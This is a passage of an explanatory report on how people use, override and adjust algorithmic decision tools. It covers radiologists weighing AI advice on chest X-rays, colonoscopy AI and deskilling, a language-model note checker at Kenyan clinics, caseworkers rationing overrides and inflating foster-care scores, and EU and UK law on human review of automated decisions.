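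Letting people change a tool's output may be necessary to get them to use it. In the experiments reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly.

This is a different argument for discretion from any based on private information. It can hold even if every adjustment makes the tool a little worse, provided that enough additional people use it. Suppose that staff are right 60 percent of the time on their own and the tool is right 80 percent of the time:

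| | Share of staff who use the tool | Accuracy when they use it | Accuracy across all staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output fixed | 40% | 80% | 68% |
| Output adjustable | 80% | 76% | 72.8% |

The adjustments in this invented example cost four points of accuracy, but overall accuracy still rises by nearly five. More generally, let *g* be the tool's advantage over a person working alone, *c* the accuracy lost through adjustments, *s* the share of staff who use a fixed tool and *a* the share who use an adjustable one. Allowing adjustments pays if *a*(*g* − *c*) is greater than *sg*, which means that

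*c* < *g*(1 − *s*/*a*)

Here the limit is 20 × (1 − 0.5), or 10 points. Adjustments that lose more than that would cancel out the benefit of wider use.

The size of the permitted adjustment therefore matters. The city's restaurant inspectors could depart from their lists as much as they liked, and they mostly visited restaurants they chose themselves. Letting each inspector replace, say, three restaurants on a list of 20 would be closer to the slight modifications in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, and would limit the harm from bad substitutions.

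The argument doesn't apply where people cannot refuse the tool. Then *s* equals *a* and the limit on *c* is zero, so adjustments are worth allowing only if they improve decisions. Zalando is in that position, so it doesn't need to tolerate harmful discounts to keep its algorithm in use.

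## Medicine: how doctors weigh AI advice and change with use

Zalando can impose its algorithm's prices on managers who disagree. Hospitals can rarely do this, because the medical AI that US regulators approve usually supports a doctor, who makes the decision. The tool's usefulness therefore depends on how well doctors combine its advice with what they already know. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, an AI that was more accurate than most of them did not raise their average accuracy.

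Using AI for months may also change doctors. In Poland, doctors who had grown used to an AI found fewer precancerous growths when it was off, although other changes at their clinics may explain the drop. In Kenya, clinicians made fewer errors when a language model checked their notes, but a later randomized trial found no clear benefit to patients.

### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

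The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. Some radiologists read the same patients' images under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's readings of the same image with and without the AI.

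The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model that was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and based its predictions only on the image. The experiment began in January 2022, according to its registry entry (Agarwal (2023), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*). The model is old by current standards, but a more accurate one would not necessarily fix the mistakes people make when combining evidence.

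Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists assessed every patient, which avoids the selective labels problem, but their judgments could still be wrong.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

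The average effect was close to zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled out a condition.

Distrust does not seem to explain this. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, and only 16 percent thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy also made no clear difference.

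### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two errors. One is *automation neglect*, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own. The other is double counting, because the AI's reading and their own come from the same X-ray. They describe a radiologist's final estimate with this equation:

log odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds without the AI)

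The evidence term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and count only what the AI added to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, these radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, and counted the AI's evidence as if it were entirely new.

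An example shows why that second error matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 60 of them and of 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Of the 240 patients with a shadow, 60 are ill, so a radiologist who sees the shadow should estimate the risk at 25 percent. The AI detects the same shadow and nothing else, so it also predicts 25 percent. Its prediction adds no information, so the correct estimate is still 25 percent.

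A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent test would reason like this:

1. Before the X-ray, the odds of illness are 1 to 9.
2. The shadow is three times as common among ill patients (60 percent against 20 percent), which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent.
3. The AI's prediction looks like another piece of evidence of the same strength, which raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50 percent.

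The typical radiologist in the experiment behaved as if a missed condition were twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies ordering follow-up when the risk exceeds one in three. A radiologist who double counts would therefore order follow-up for a patient whose true risk is one in four.

Automation neglect limits the damage. With the estimated weights, the radiologist in the example would estimate about 34 percent instead of 50. If it were the only error, AI advice could not make decisions worse, because radiologists would adjust their estimates in the right direction, but by too little.

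Double counting can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI usually predicts a 60 percent chance of illness for a shadow like this one, and this time it predicts only 25 percent. The lower prediction is evidence against illness, but a radiologist who compares it only with the 10 percent base rate will take it as evidence for illness.

To test this account, Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by how someone who double counts would respond to the AI, then checked how the radiologists' errors had changed. The error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which is coded as 0 or 1. It averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

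| Expected response to the AI's prediction | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

These changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, which explains the flat average. The double-counting model also fitted the data better than the alternatives the researchers tried, though they had not preregistered this analysis. They do not claim to know whether radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked.

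*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations. The Colorado child-protection teams may have combined evidence better partly because their score left out the allegation they were discussing, so the score overlapped less with what they knew.

### Assigning each image to the doctor or the AI

If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, the AI could decide the clearest cases and pass the rest to a radiologist together with its prediction. Because they do not, Agarwal and colleagues argue that most images should go to one or the other:

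- When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, it is more accurate alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction. Using it alone also saves the radiologist's time, which AI assistance does not.
- When the AI is unsure, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, and they do better without seeing its prediction.

The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate division would reduce the harm from errors and save about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient, compared with having radiologists read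 every image unaided.

McLaughlin and Spiess draw on a similar idea in proposing that a tool give no advice when its predictions are least certain. Agarwal and colleagues' scheme goes further by also removing the doctor's discretion in clear cases.

They calculated these gains from the experiment and did not try the scheme in a hospital. The calculation handles one condition at a time, but an X-ray may show several. Even if the AI's prediction were hidden, radiologists would know they were receiving the images that were difficult for the AI, and might read them differently.

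An alternative is to train radiologists to combine the evidence correctly. The researchers estimate that if radiologists could learn this, many more cases should go to them with AI assistance. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data and found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This makes it sensible to teach self-assessment, though the finding does not show that teaching it would work.

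The experiment gave radiologists little chance to learn from using the AI, but a study of a tool in everyday use suggests that their behavior can change a great deal. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the cases it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year.

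The doctors may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but many diagnostic errors don't cause deaths. The study was also observational, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected the results.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Doctors who come to rely on a tool may do worse without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish clinics (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Late in 2021 the clinics began using an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The AI was on some days and off others as part of a larger trial.

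The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 procedures. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
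| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6 percentage points seen in procedures done without AI is statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill, and three months would be a short time for such experienced doctors to lose much skill.

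The study had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have worked faster, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent on each examination, which would have helped test whether they worked faster.

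The detection rate with AI gives some reason to suspect such a change. In randomized trials, this kind of AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, yet these doctors found adenomas slightly less often with it than they had before they started using it. Busier clinics or different patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. But the same could happen if the doctors had become less attentive in general, since they still have to steer the camera to the right places.

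Some of the drop may also be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The largest falls were at the clinics that had found the most adenomas beforehand. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per procedure did not change.

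A more optimistic editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

The loss, if real, also means that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. Doctors in those trials often alternated between using AI and working without it. If the AI made them less attentive on the days without it, they would have done worse on those days than doctors who had never used it.

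### A language model that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model to review clinicians' notes during visits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in a baby's chest and credited the tool with helping to catch a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

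The tool runs whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the medications. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a safety problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for advice, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits.

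Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Doctors who did not know which visits had involved the tool reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

In the first month, clinicians received only initial training. Many left red alerts unresolved, so Penda began actively promoting the tool. Respected colleagues coached the others, and clinicians saw how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. They still had the final say, but now had a social reason to take the alerts seriously.

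| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | Next seven weeks, with active support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

By the end, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in about 20 percent of visits. The figure was 40 percent for the other clinicians, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show.

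Active support probably contributed to the improvement, but the study cannot isolate its effect because Penda also made the software faster and revised its instructions during the first month. The support did not reach everyone, as the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse toward the end.

The reviewers judged only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the errors the tool appeared to prevent may have been omissions from the record. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Patients' reports of whether they felt better showed no significant difference.

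Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the first alert in any section was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among those who used it, and stayed at 45 to 50 percent among the rest. These alerts respond to the clinician's first attempt, so the fall suggests clinicians were avoiding mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may have learned better medicine, or what to write to avoid an alert. The tool stayed on throughout, so the study does not show how they would have performed without it, which is what the Polish study measured.

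The design of the tools could explain why clinicians seemed to learn from AI Consult but become less attentive with the colonoscopy AI. The colonoscopy AI marks a growth while the doctor is still looking for it. AI Consult gives feedback after the clinician has written something down, so the clinician still has to make a first attempt. Neither study tested this explanation.

### The randomized trial at the same clinics

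Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a trial in 2025 to test whether fewer errors in the notes meant healthier patients, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

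Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose clinician did not. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the data are consistent with anything from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a modest one, partly because treatment so rarely failed.

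Expert reviewers did find better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes when clinicians had the tool. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it before. Anything they had learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged about 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28 percent of cases. Complete rejections were too few to account for all the unjustified responses, many of which must have involved following only part of the advice.

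This suggests that better use of the alerts could improve care, though not necessarily by much. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer ones to perform better. The benefit of a better model would still depend on clinicians acting on its advice.

### How these results compare with the wider evidence

The radiologists did no better with AI than without it, whereas people in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues usually did better with AI than alone.

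In the radiology data, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which doctors gained from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to trust the tool, but the radiology data also do not support applying that idea to individual doctors. Their suggestion concerns a pattern across different tasks, which may not hold among people doing the same task.

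The meta-analysis included only experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library, but the team's 2026 update found similar results with generative AI. MIT Sloan reports that the original analysis found combining people and AI more promising for tasks that involve creating content. Writing notes and a treatment plan is closer to creating content than estimating the probability of a condition is, which may help explain why Penda's clinicians improved their records.

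Neither Penda study tested the language model alone, so neither can show whether clinicians with the tool did better than the model would have. In a future trial, the model could write its own plan for each visit, and reviewers could compare that plan with those of clinicians working with and without the tool.

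## Homeless services and foster care: caseworkers who ration overrides or adjust inputs

A caseworker with one free apartment and several homeless families has less freedom to override an algorithm than a radiologist does. Giving the apartment to one family leaves none for the next, while rejecting the AI's advice on one X-ray doesn't stop the radiologist from rejecting it on another. Scarcity may lead staff to adapt in ways that a count of right and wrong overrides would miss. They may save a helpful override for a case where it would help more, or change the information entered into the tool instead of overriding its output.

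Records from homeless services in St. Louis are consistent with caseworkers rationing their overrides, but simpler explanations fit the records at least as well. There is more direct evidence that caseworkers alter inputs. At a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin, staff told researchers that caseworkers raised foster children's scores to get foster parents a higher payment.

### How scarcity turns staff into policymakers

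Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, first published in 1980, is the classic account of such behavior among teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public on the government's behalf. These officials are supposed to respond to each person individually, but they have too many people to deal with and too little time and money. Lipsky calls this a "built-in contradiction" in the job, and it leads them to develop routines for handling people in bulk.

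Lipsky argues that these routines and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If a city promised housing to every homeless family but had room for only one in five, its actual policy would be the way its caseworkers chose which families to house.

Lipsky accepts that the routines sometimes help the client, but thinks that over many cases they can divert a policy from its purpose and undermine equal treatment. A scoring tool does not create more apartments or foster homes, so staff will probably develop routines for dealing with it too.

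### The neediest household or the one that would gain most

Policies for homeless services often give priority to the most vulnerable households, but evaluators often judge caseworkers by results such as how many households stay housed, which favors those that would benefit most. A person with a severe illness may need housing more urgently than a parent who has just lost a job, but the parent may be more likely to keep the home. Kidney allocation involves a similar conflict between a patient's claim to an organ and the chance that someone will use it.

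Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who repeatedly faces this conflict. In each of *T* periods, two households arrive and one place is free. The default gives the place to the worse-off household, but the caseworker may override it. The caseworker wants to maximize total welfare but can override only *K* times. This budget represents limits such as the number of places, supervisors' tolerance and staff time.

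The gain from an override is how much more the other household would benefit from the place than the needier household would, or zero if the needier one would benefit at least as much. The households' initial welfare does not affect the gain, because it adds the same amount to total welfare whoever gets the place.

The basic model assumes that benefit is unrelated to need, so an override would help half the time. With ten households competing for the place, the neediest would also gain the most only one time in ten. If needier households tend to benefit more, as they may in practice, helpful overrides will be rarer.

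### When to use an override and when to save it

Let *W*(*t*, *k*) be the extra welfare the caseworker can expect from having *k* overrides left with *t* periods to go, compared with following the default every time. The caseworker sees the gain available now and has two options:

- Override, for a total of: gain now + *W*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)
- Follow the default, for a total of: *W*(*t* − 1, *k*)

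Overriding is better when

gain now > *W*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *W*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override, which today's gain must exceed for the caseworker to use it now.

In the simplest interesting case, a caseworker has one override to use over two periods. In the last period, the caseworker has no reason to save it and uses it whenever it would help. Saving the override until then is therefore worth the average gain, with cases where overriding wouldn't help counted as zero. The caseworker should override in the first period only if the gain exceeds that average.

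Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two weeks. In half of weeks an override would achieve nothing, in a quarter it would gain 2 units of welfare, and in a quarter it would gain 10. Saving the override for the second week gains 3 units on average, so in the first week the caseworker should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. This rule yields 4.75 units on average (a one-quarter chance of 10 and a three-quarters chance of saving an override worth 3). Using the override at the first opportunity for any gain yields 4.5.

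The same steps work for longer periods. With three weeks to go and one override, the threshold in the first week rises to 4.75, the value just calculated for one override over two weeks. With two overrides, it falls to 1.25, the difference between the value of two overrides over the last two weeks (6 units) and the value of one (4.75), so a gain of 2 would be enough to justify using one.

A caseworker who accepts the default and passes up a gain of 2 knows that overriding it would be better for the current households. An evaluator who looked only at that decision would count it as a failure to correct the tool. When overrides are limited, a low override rate therefore does not show that staff agree with the default.

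### Why rare, large gains call for patience

The rows of this table differ only in the spread of the gains. In each row, an override helps in half of the weeks and the average gain over all weeks is 3, so the first-week threshold is also 3.

| Gain when an override would help | Chance of overriding in week 1 | Chance of overriding in week 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or 7, equally likely | 50% | 25% |
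| 2 or 10, equally likely | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 nine times in ten, otherwise 42 | 5% | 47.5% |

In the last row, a few very large gains raise the average, so nearly every case falls below it and the caseworker usually waits. One such gain might come from a placement that prevents an imminent danger to someone's safety. When the gains are all similar, as in the top row, the caseworker has little reason to wait because a better case is unlikely to come along.

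The size of the gains does not by itself affect which cases the caseworker overrides. If every gain in the table were ten times larger, the threshold would be ten times larger too. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of periods and overrides, provided that the distribution of households' possible benefits is only stretched or shifted. Two agencies with the same budgets could therefore have very different override rates early on, even if their cases were equally important on average.

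In the model, the caseworker must know the exact gain in the current case and the odds of every future one. The busy officials Lipsky describes would more likely use a rule of thumb, such as keeping one place back for emergencies, which could produce similar behavior without any calculation.

### Overrides in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and provides more intensive help.

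The caseworkers had no scoring tool or written default in those years, so the researchers reconstructed a default with a short decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that predicts the usual placement from 34 facts about a household, such as age, income and disability. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the prediction. By this measure, about 21 percent of placements were overrides.

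Overrides were generally more likely after housing places opened up. The table shows how the odds of an override changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of households that had left each type of housing in the previous seven days.

| Recent departures | Odds of moving a household up to transitional housing | Odds of moving a household down to shelter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 more from transitional housing | +10% (not significant) | −19% |
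| 5.7 more from emergency shelter | −16% | +16% |

In the model, a vacant place reduces the downside of an override and so lowers the threshold for using one. But the pattern is somewhat fragile. When the researchers instead counted departures in the previous calendar week, only the link between shelter departures and fewer moves up remained statistically significant.

The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were highest in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, and 29 to 41 percent lower in November, December and June. In the model, staff use overrides early when the gains are fairly similar and waiting brings little advantage.

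### Why the records do not prove the model

Caseworkers would respond to free places even if they never thought about a budget, because a household can only go where there is a bed. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that this finding would fit any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity.

Work schedules could explain the Monday peak. Fewer staff work on weekends, so difficult decisions may wait until Monday. A busier day would not by itself raise the share of overrides, but households that have waited all weekend may be in worse shape, and the usual placement may suit fewer of them.

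The details of the timing fit the model poorly. In the model, a caseworker uses the budget by moving a household up to transitional housing and saves it by moving one down to shelter. But the Monday and October peaks are statistically significant only for moves down. Moves up did not differ significantly on Mondays or in any month.

The decline after October was also brief. The odds of an override were lowest in December and had almost returned to October's level by February, whereas staff using up an annual budget would be expected to override less as the year went on. The researchers looked for signs that caseworkers became more sensitive to the remaining places later in the year, and found none. The lack of such signs is only weak evidence against the model, which does not require that sensitivity to keep growing until the end of the year.

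Even in theory, the model gives little reason to expect a strong early peak in overrides. The gain from an override is the difference between two households' benefits, and small differences are the most common, so caseworkers usually do better to skip them at first. In the researchers' two-period simulations, early overrides were slightly more common than late ones, and only when all households benefited almost equally.

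Another problem is that the decision tree reconstructs the default from what caseworkers usually did, whereas the default in the model is to serve the neediest household. If caseworkers usually favored households that would benefit most, that would become the reconstructed default, and a caseworker who put need first would appear to be overriding it. Some apparent overrides may also be errors in the tree's predictions. Trees of different sizes gave similar results, so the findings do not depend on one particular tree, but this does not show that any of the trees captured a real policy.

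There is better evidence that caseworkers considered benefit as well as need. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), an earlier study of homelessness placements, found that caseworkers mostly used discretion for less vulnerable households. By the researchers' estimates, the households they moved to more intensive help gained significantly more than randomly chosen households would have, while those they moved to less intensive help showed no similar loss. This suggests that caseworkers had at least some skill at finding households that would benefit.

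None of this shows that caseworkers saved overrides for later. To test that, an agency could randomly assign caseworkers different numbers of overrides and have them record the expected gain in every case. If the model is right, those with fewer overrides should require a larger expected gain before using one.

### A foster-care score that sets the payment

In the St. Louis study, caseworkers departed from a default openly, at least in that their placements were recorded. Staff who adjust a tool's inputs, by contrast, appear to follow it perfectly.

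*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes this at a child-welfare agency that serves about 900 families. It draws on observations of 55 meetings over eight months and interviews with 20 staff. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork in the same system. The interviewees in the two papers have largely the same jobs and years of experience, so it is safest to treat the papers as one body of evidence.

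The agency must use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment, which has 104 items. A caseworker completes it within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. Caseworkers are supposed to speak to teachers and others who know the child, but because of heavy caseloads they usually speak only to the foster parents.

The designers of CANS meant it to help the people around a child share information and plan care. The state also uses the scores to recommend mental-health services, choose one of five levels of foster home and set foster parents' payments. Linking payment to need is sensible because a child with serious problems takes more time and effort to look after. But 17 of the 20 interviewees described CANS as the "rate-setting tool", and several said that payment had replaced the child's mental health as the purpose of the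 assessment.

Caseworkers cannot change the payment directly, so if foster parents object to the amount, the caseworker raises the child's scores until the software produces a higher payment. For payments, the tool works much like a binding rule, the last of Albright's four settings, but caseworkers use the inputs to exercise the discretion that the rule was meant to remove. In Virginia, where judges could ignore the tool, officials showed no sign of adjusting scores.

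### Why caseworkers raise the scores

The main reason staff gave was a shortage of good foster homes. If foster parents give up, the child has to move, and children who move repeatedly tend to do worse and find it harder to form lasting relationships. Staff also said the basic payment is too low. Some foster parents bargain hard, and a supervisor said that those who had received $1,500 for one child would demand the same for the next.

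The payment rule also penalizes foster parents when a child improves. If they take the child to therapy and the child's behavior gets better, the next assessment produces a lower score and their payment falls. A caseworker can prevent the cut by keeping the score high.

Staff sometimes change a score because the assessment, which covers only the previous 30 days, misses something important. One child became severely ill around the holidays every year, and each time a foster parent had to quit work to provide full-time care. The assessment could not record a crisis that staff expected, so they raised the scores in advance. The altered scores may have described the child's coming needs better than accurate answers would have.

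New caseworkers learn from experienced colleagues how to raise scores without attracting attention, so the practice has become a routine of the kind Lipsky describes. Staff disagree about whether it is legitimate. A program director compared the tool to any other policy and said staff "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people". A supervisor called it "a manipulative tool being used to barter off children".

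Neither paper counts how many assessments staff altered or compares outcomes for children whose scores were altered with outcomes for those whose scores were accurate. The fieldwork is good evidence that staff alter scores and of why they do it. The claim that altering scores keeps children in stable homes is plausible, but it rests on the judgment of the staff who do it.

### What a helpful falsehood does to the file

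The same change can help a child now and cause trouble later. Suppose a child arrives with high needs and improves greatly in six months.

| | Real need | Recorded need | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On arrival | 8 | 8 | $1,500 |
| Six months later, scored accurately | 5 | 5 | $1,000 |
| Six months later, scored for the payment | 5 | 8 | $1,500 |

If the caseworker enters the accurate score, the foster parents lose a third of their payment because they have done well, and they may decide they cannot continue. Inflating the score makes the child more likely to stay with them, but the child's file will then show no progress.

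That file then affects other decisions. The software may recommend therapy for problems the child no longer has. Saxena and Guha report that children are attending services they do not need, at the expense of an underfunded system. If the child later has to move, the inflated score may lead to a search for a more specialized foster home, which is harder to find. Most case managers leave within two years, so whoever reads the file next may not know why the score is so high.

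The errors also distort what the agency can learn from its records as a whole. An analyst who used the scores in the example to judge whether therapy works would conclude that it had failed. An algorithm trained on the scores would reproduce the inflation. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct them, because the inflation probably depends on how hard each foster parent bargains and how scarce homes are at the time.

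Staff also alter scores when the recommended type of placement is unavailable. If CANS recommends a residential care center and there are no openings, they may change the scores so that the child can go to a group home or foster home, even one poorly equipped to help. Staff may have little choice, because the child needs somewhere to sleep. But the records will then understate how many children need residential care, and the state will have less reason to provide more of it.

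Without the link to payments, scores might still be inaccurate, because each need caseworkers record means more appointments for them to arrange. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which clinicians, who earn money by treating the needs they find, were more likely than caseworkers to detect mental-health needs. Clinicians' greater medical training may explain part of the difference.

### Separating the assessment from the money

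Staff at the same agency rarely complained of having to manipulate another tool, 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"). Teams use it in meetings to discuss and score how a child is coping with trauma, how strong the child's relationships are and how much support the caregivers have. The tool does not set payments, and the agency's leaders refused to combine the seven scores into one number because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single measure.

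Most interviewees liked 7ei and said it improved their discussions. This supports the idea that staff alter CANS scores more because of the payment than because they dislike scoring. The comparison is imperfect because 7ei also came with extensive training, and teams score it together, which makes it harder for one person to change a score unnoticed.

The state could keep paying more for children with greater needs and still remove much of the reason to falsify scores by letting a caseworker record the child's real condition and separately request a higher payment, giving a reason such as "placement at risk" or "crisis expected in December". It could also keep the payment steady for a time after a child improves. Requests would take staff time and the state might refuse some, so a caseworker desperate to keep a child in a good home might still find it easier to change the score.

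## What the law asks of the person who decides

Legal rules on algorithms often depend on whether a person made the decision, and much less on whether the person made it well. In the EU, the UK and the US federal government, fully automated decisions trigger duties that may not apply when a person uses the same software but makes the final decision. An organization can therefore avoid some duties by adding a reviewer, so regulators have had to work out when a reviewer's involvement is real.

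Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low. After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company almost 825 million euros, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

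The fine against Uber relies mainly on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With several exceptions, the article gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". If Uber employees had properly considered each case before suspending a driver, Article 22 would not have applied, even if they had reached the same result every time.

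### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK used to have much the same restriction. As Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains, a 2025 act replaced it with a more permissive system that took effect on February 5, 2026. Organizations may now let software make most significant decisions alone if they provide the four safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which is in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*. They must:

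- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest the decision

Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under the new rules, a company might lawfully let software suspend drivers if it told them and let them appeal to a person. The driver could lose income before anyone looked at the case, which was Verdier's objection.

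The safeguards in Article 22C apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". They give someone refused a benefit by software alone a specific right to contest the refusal. If an official relied on the same software to make the decision, the person has to challenge the refusal under other law, such as the ordinary rules on benefit appeals.

The legislation does not define "meaningful", though it lets ministers decide by regulation which cases qualify. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), suggests that the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, be able to influence it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot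 checks are not enough. In one of the guidance's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

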